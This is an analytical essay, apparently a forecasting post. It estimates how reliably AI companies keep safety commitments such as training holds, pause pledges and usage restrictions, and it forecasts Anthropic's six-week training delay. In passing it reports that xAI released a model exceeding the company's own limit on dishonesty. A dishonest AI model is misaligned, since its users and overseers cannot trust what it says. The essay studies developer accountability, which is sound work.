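A standard correction, devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace in the 18th century, estimates the chance that developers will keep their next promise as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of resolved promises and k is the number they kept. This is like adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken promise to the record. For temporary holds, where six of seven were kept, it gives (6 + 1)/(7 + 2), which is 7/9 or 78 percent. The two imaginary cases affect the estimate much more with 7 real cases than they would with 700.

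The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the cases, every underlying rate p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. If developers keep their promises at rate p, the probability of k kept promises and n − k failures is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Plotting that expression against p and scaling it so that the area under the curve is 1 gives the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The average of this distribution is Laplace's estimate, and its spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

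For temporary holds, the parameters are 7 and 2, so the probability that the true rate is below x is 8x⁷ − 7x⁸. This equals 5 percent when x is 0.53 and 95 percent when x is 0.95. If the cases are independent and fairly chosen, the rate therefore has a 90 percent probability of lying between 53 and 95 percent.

| Group | Kept / resolved | Raw share | Laplace's estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
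| Temporary holds | 6 of 7 | 86% | 78% | 53–95% |
| Open-ended restrictions | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% | 5–52% |
| Conditional promises | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% | 5–52% |
| All | 8 of 19 | 42% | 43% | 26–61% |

The overall rate of 43 percent is a poor starting point for estimating whether a particular promise will be kept, because it depends on how many promises of each kind are in the record. The 25 percent rate for open-ended restrictions is also misleading, because it leaves out the six that are still in effect.

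### Promises that are still running

Scoring an open promise as kept assumes that it will never be broken. On 30 January 2025, this method would have counted Google's promise not to build AI for weapons as kept, but Google dropped that promise five days later, after more than six and a half years.

Leaving out the open promises instead makes the rate of kept promises look too low. A promise with no end point almost always either continues or fails, so nearly all the resolved cases are failures. The one exception here is the promise about GPT-6.1 Astra, which counts as kept because OpenAI has replaced the model and now has little reason to release it.

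The yearly rate of withdrawal is the number of restrictions that ended, including those that lapsed, divided by the total years that all restrictions, ended and open, have run. The five that ended, at Google, Axon, IBM, Meta and OpenAI, ran for about 17 years in total. The six open ones have run for about 22, leaving out GPT-6.1 Astra, which would add only a few weeks. That makes five endings in 39 years, or about 13 percent a year.

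At that rate, an open-ended restriction has an 87 percent chance of lasting one year, a 76 percent chance of lasting two (0.87 × 0.87), and about an even chance of lasting five. The five-year chance is well above 25 percent, but below the 57 percent that Laplace's rule would give if all six open restrictions counted as kept for good.

Five endings are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and they are compatible with anything from about 5 to 27 percent a year. The method also gives every year equal weight. Microsoft's six and a half years of not selling to police, who had never been its customers, count three times as much as Anthropic's two years of refusing the Pentagon, which are probably better evidence of how a developer behaves under pressure.

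### How the total depends on the counting rules

| Rule | Kept / resolved | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The main count | 8 of 19 | 43% |
| Leave withdrawn promises out | 8 of 14 | 56% |
| Count withdrawn promises as kept | 13 of 19 | 67% |
| Count untested promises as kept | 10 of 21 | 48% |
| Count open promises as kept | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| Count each company once | 1.2 of 7 | 24% |
| Take the stricter view of doubtful "kept" codes | 4 of 19 | 24% |
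| Take the developer's side in doubtful lapses | 11 of 19 | 57% |
| Leave the September pause as lapsed | 7 of 19 | 38% |

Whether withdrawals count as failures matters most when judging whether AI companies are honest. For that purpose, 67 percent is defensible, because a company that openly cancels a promise has not deceived anyone about its current policy. Withdrawals do count as failures if the question is whether a model will stay off the market. The choice doesn't affect the rate for temporary holds, because developers withdrew none of them.

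The main count leaves out the two untested promises, both Anthropic's. Counting them as kept would raise the estimate for conditional promises from 25 to 40 percent, although neither is known to have required Anthropic to do anything yet.

Giving each company equal weight lowers the rate the most. OpenAI kept six of its nine resolved promises and Anthropic kept two of four, while Google, Meta, IBM, Axon and xAI kept none of their combined six. The average of the seven companies' shares is 17 percent, or 24 percent after Laplace's correction. The other five companies may not be less reliable, because only one of their six promises, the hold on Imagen, was a temporary hold. The evidence on temporary holds therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it doesn't show that the 78 percent rate applies to xAI or Meta.

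The stricter view changes four of the debatable codes, those for GPT-2, Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra and ASL-3. The lenient view accepts that Google's content filters were the safeguards it had promised for Imagen, that OpenAI had in effect written a Critical standard, and that OpenAI's safeguards for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex met its own policy. Disagreement about a handful of codes therefore moves the rate from 24 to 57 percent, nearly the same spread as the statistical range. Clearer promises would narrow this spread, but more careful arithmetic would not.

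### Biases in the record

Outsiders see only the promises that companies announce and the failures that somebody notices. A journalist happened to notice that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use, but other companies may have deleted similar lines unnoticed. Any such cases would be missing from the record, making the estimated rate of kept commitments too high. Companies may also prefer to wait until they are fairly sure they can complete a hold before announcing it, which is one reason to leave OpenAI's two-week training pause uncoded.

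Publicity can bias the record in the other direction, toward failures. Two of the failures, xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, entered the record through coverage of apparent violations. Nobody compiles a matching list of releases that followed the rules. Without those two cases, the overall estimate rises to 47 percent and the estimate for conditional promises to 33 percent. Google's promise on weapons would probably have entered the record whether or not Google kept it, because it was already famous in 2018.

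The net effect of these biases can't be calculated. Unnoticed lapses probably matter most for open-ended restrictions, which can end long after people stop watching. They matter less for a hold on a major model, because its release is hard to miss.

The cases are also less independent than the beta distribution requires. The same executives made several of OpenAI's decisions between August and October 2026, during one series of security problems. If the three temporary holds from that period count as a single kept promise, developers kept four of five, and the estimate falls from 78 to 71 percent. The range widens to between 42 and 94 percent.

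Companies also influence one another, so a change of mood can affect several promises at once. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Developers kept five of the eight promises that were resolved in 2026, compared with three of the 11 resolved earlier. They may have become more careful, or 2026 may have produced more short holds. If competition intensified again in 2027, several promises could fail together, and a range that treats the cases as independent would understate that risk.

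### Features that go with keeping a promise

A developer's incentives suggest that five conditions should make it more likely to keep a promise: a short term, little sacrifice, an outside checker, no similar product from a rival, and no escape clause. The record allows a rough count for four of them.

| Feature | Kept with the feature | Kept without it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer named a date or a step of its own that would end the hold | 6 of 7 | 2 of 12 |
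| Outsiders tested or reviewed the model before the hold ended | 4 of 4 | 4 of 15 |
| No similar rival product is recorded | 5 of 12 | 3 of 7 |
| The policy had no escape clause | 7 of 13 | 1 of 6 |

Having a stated end is the feature most strongly associated with a commitment being kept, partly because an open-ended promise can rarely be counted as kept. Comparing temporary holds with conditional promises avoids this problem. Developers kept six of seven temporary holds and one of six conditional promises. If the seven successes were distributed at random among the 13 cases, six or more would be temporary holds only about once in 40 tries. This result would be quite persuasive in an experiment, but it is less so here because the groups were defined after the outcomes were known and two companies accounted for all the successes.

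The difference arises because OpenAI already knew what delaying its open-weight model would involve, and roughly what it would cost, when it did so in July 2025. When Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop if its protections fell behind, it did not know how capable its models would be, what its rivals would be doing or whether governments would have stepped in. By the time it could estimate the cost of stopping, it had good commercial reasons to reconsider, and it had kept the power to rewrite the policy. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) criticizes OpenAI and Google DeepMind for keeping the same power over their own policies.

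The benefit of outside review is unclear. Developers kept all four promises that had it: GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight model, Astra and the first general release of a Mythos-level model. But all four were temporary holds, and developers also kept two of the three temporary holds without known outside review. None of the reviewers could forbid a release. They mainly provided evidence that the developer had done the work it promised, which makes it easier to justify coding a promise as "kept" but doesn't necessarily make the developer more careful. Axon's ethics board is a warning, since the promise it secured ended three years after most of its members had resigned.

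Developers kept their promises about as often when a rival is known to have offered something similar before the hold ended (three of seven, or 43 percent) as in the other cases (five of 12, or 42 percent), though some of those 12 may have had rivals that went unrecorded. Competition does seem to affect how developers justify ending a hold, as it did with GPT-2 and Fable 5, but in both cases the developer had nearly finished the work it had promised.

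Competition probably does more damage to promises that might require a long stop. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. They had a reason to want this help, since it would also protect their employers from rivals, but they were well placed to observe the pressure. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

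The effect of escape clauses can't be separated from the effect of making a promise conditional in this record, because all six resolved conditional promises were in policies with an escape clause and none of the other resolved promises were. No developer is known to have openly used its clause in these six cases. The clauses may still have mattered by making promises look negotiable inside the company, but the companies mostly found it easier to rewrite or reinterpret their policies than to use the clauses.

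Cost is the hardest of the five to measure, because developers rarely publish what a hold costs them. None of the eight kept promises is known to have required giving up a large contract, and the longest delay among them, almost nine months, was for GPT-2, which OpenAI was not selling. IBM and Axon kept their promises until a contract or a product made doing so expensive. Anthropic's limits on military use are the clearest exception. Anthropic has lost access to Pentagon contracts because of these limits and has kept them in place, but the case is unresolved, so it can't yet count as evidence that developers keep costly promises to the end.

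### Will Anthropic's training delay last six weeks?

Temporary holds are the right reference class for Anthropic's delay, which gives a starting estimate of 78 percent. That figure counts Imagen as a failure because Google let the hold lapse without showing that it had fixed the problems it named. Anthropic promised to wait until January regardless of what it has achieved by then, so it cannot fail in quite that way. None of the seven completed temporary holds is known to have ended before its stated date or before the developer had at least added some protection. Counting all seven as successes gives (7 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 89 percent.

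The details of this case justify a somewhat higher estimate. The wait is short, part of it had already passed when Anthropic announced it, and METR and other evaluators work inside the company. Keeping the promise may also require little sacrifice. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing smaller research and development work, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", as Rojas reports.

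If the delay is such a small sacrifice, Anthropic would gain little by breaking the commitment. Afterimage, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, did not expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because faking one now would throw away the trust Anthropic has "for very minor gains". Anthropic is also newly listed, and shareholders might sue if a public statement about its main research programme turned out to be false.

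A reasonable forecast is therefore about a 95 percent chance that Anthropic waits at least six weeks and does not start pretraining its next model before January. The remaining 5 percent covers an early start prompted by a rival's breakthrough or a government request, and the possibility that Anthropic defines "next model" narrowly enough to start pretraining a similar one in December.

The chance that outsiders will be able to code the delay as kept is lower, perhaps 75 percent. Anthropic has not published its original planned start date, and Rojas notes that it has given no public date for the January start either. If the company never says when pretraining began, outsiders will have to code the delay as a lapse, even though the company probably waited.

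Success would also be weak evidence that a developer would keep harder promises. Giving up two or three days of progress shows that it can follow a schedule, but not whether it would pause if pausing meant losing the lead.

### Will a conditional promise made today stand for two years?

This forecast is about whether a developer weakens the promise by December 2028, even if nothing has triggered it. The 25 percent estimate for conditional promises is only a rough guide, because it covers promises that were triggered. The history of the published policies is a better guide.

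Anthropic published its promise to pause in September 2023 and broadened the escape clause 13 months later. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and added its clause about rivals 16 months later. Google DeepMind first published a framework in 2024, according to The AI Downside, and by February 2025 Google had written that its adoption of the protocols might depend on other developers. Meta published its framework around the Seoul deadline of February 2025, and by the following summer the Future of Life Institute found that the company had retreated from its promises to pause. None of the four promises went two years without being weakened. From these cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance that such a promise would do so at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 17 percent, with a range from 1 to 45 percent.

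Those four cases are the best known, and three of them attracted attention partly because the companies changed their policies. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine companies' frameworks, presumably including these. No known published comparison has established that the other five companies left their conditions unchanged, but if they did, developers would have kept five of nine, or about 55 percent, which is close to an upper limit.

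A yearly failure rate gives a figure in between. The eight conditional promises in the table ran for a combined total of about nine years, counting the ASL-3 promise from 2023, and five of them failed, or roughly 0.54 failures a year. If the risk stayed constant, a promise's chance of lasting two years would be e^(−2 × 0.54), or about 34 percent.

About 25 percent seems a fair forecast of the chance that a single leading developer will keep a promise to stop at a future threshold. The forecast should be lower if the developer expects to reach the threshold within the two years, and higher if the threshold is remote. It would not apply to a halt required by law, since the developer could no longer drop it at will.

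A proposal from late 2026 could raise the odds that developers keep their commitments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model has learned to predict text before its later training. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve and discussed the measure's advantages and drawbacks. Neither company is known to have committed to a limit.

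If several leading developers adopted the same limit, each would have less reason to fear falling behind, and that fear was Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause. A numerical limit would also make a breach easier to identify, as xAI's did. But developers measure their own loss, and Kaplan notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay under the limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable. The milestone for monitoring would also need a number, or each company could decide when it had reached it. The estimated chance that a promise will be kept might be 40 percent for a joint promise with both numbers published, but should stay at 25 percent or below for one company's promise with neither.

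### Does counting broken promises discourage companies from making them?

OpenAI and Anthropic made 20 of the 29 promises in the table. Mistral, which still had no frontier safety framework in June 2026, is not in the table and so has no broken promises counted against it. Counting broken promises can make companies that commit themselves look worse than companies that never do, even though a developer that makes ten serious promises and breaks four may well be safer than one that makes none.

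Companies can also avoid being found in breach by writing promises that nobody can check. xAI's breach is clear only because the company published a number. If it had promised to "aim for low rates of dishonesty", it could have released the same model without any risk of being counted as breaking its promise. Anthropic softened its wording in 2026. Criticism over the old promise may have encouraged this, though Anthropic had other reasons too.

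The evidence is mixed, however. Anthropic lost some people's trust when it dropped the promise to pause, but the criticism did not deter it from making specific promises. Nine months later, in November, it announced a training delay with a date and a waiting period with a fixed number of days.

Failing to count how often developers keep their commitments is also harmful. When companies missed their emissions targets, hardly anyone noticed, and the companies had already received good publicity for setting them. If nobody follows up on AI promises, a developer that intends to keep them gets no more credit than one that doesn't, and has less reason to accept the expense.

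A better-designed count could answer most of the objection. It would assess every major developer, including Mistral, on the same measures, such as delaying a release until outsiders have tested the safeguards. For each measure, it would record whether the developer took it, promised it but didn't take it, or never promised it. Breaking a promise would then rank no lower than never making one. A promise too vague for an outsider to check would count as no promise, so a company would gain nothing by making its wording vaguer.
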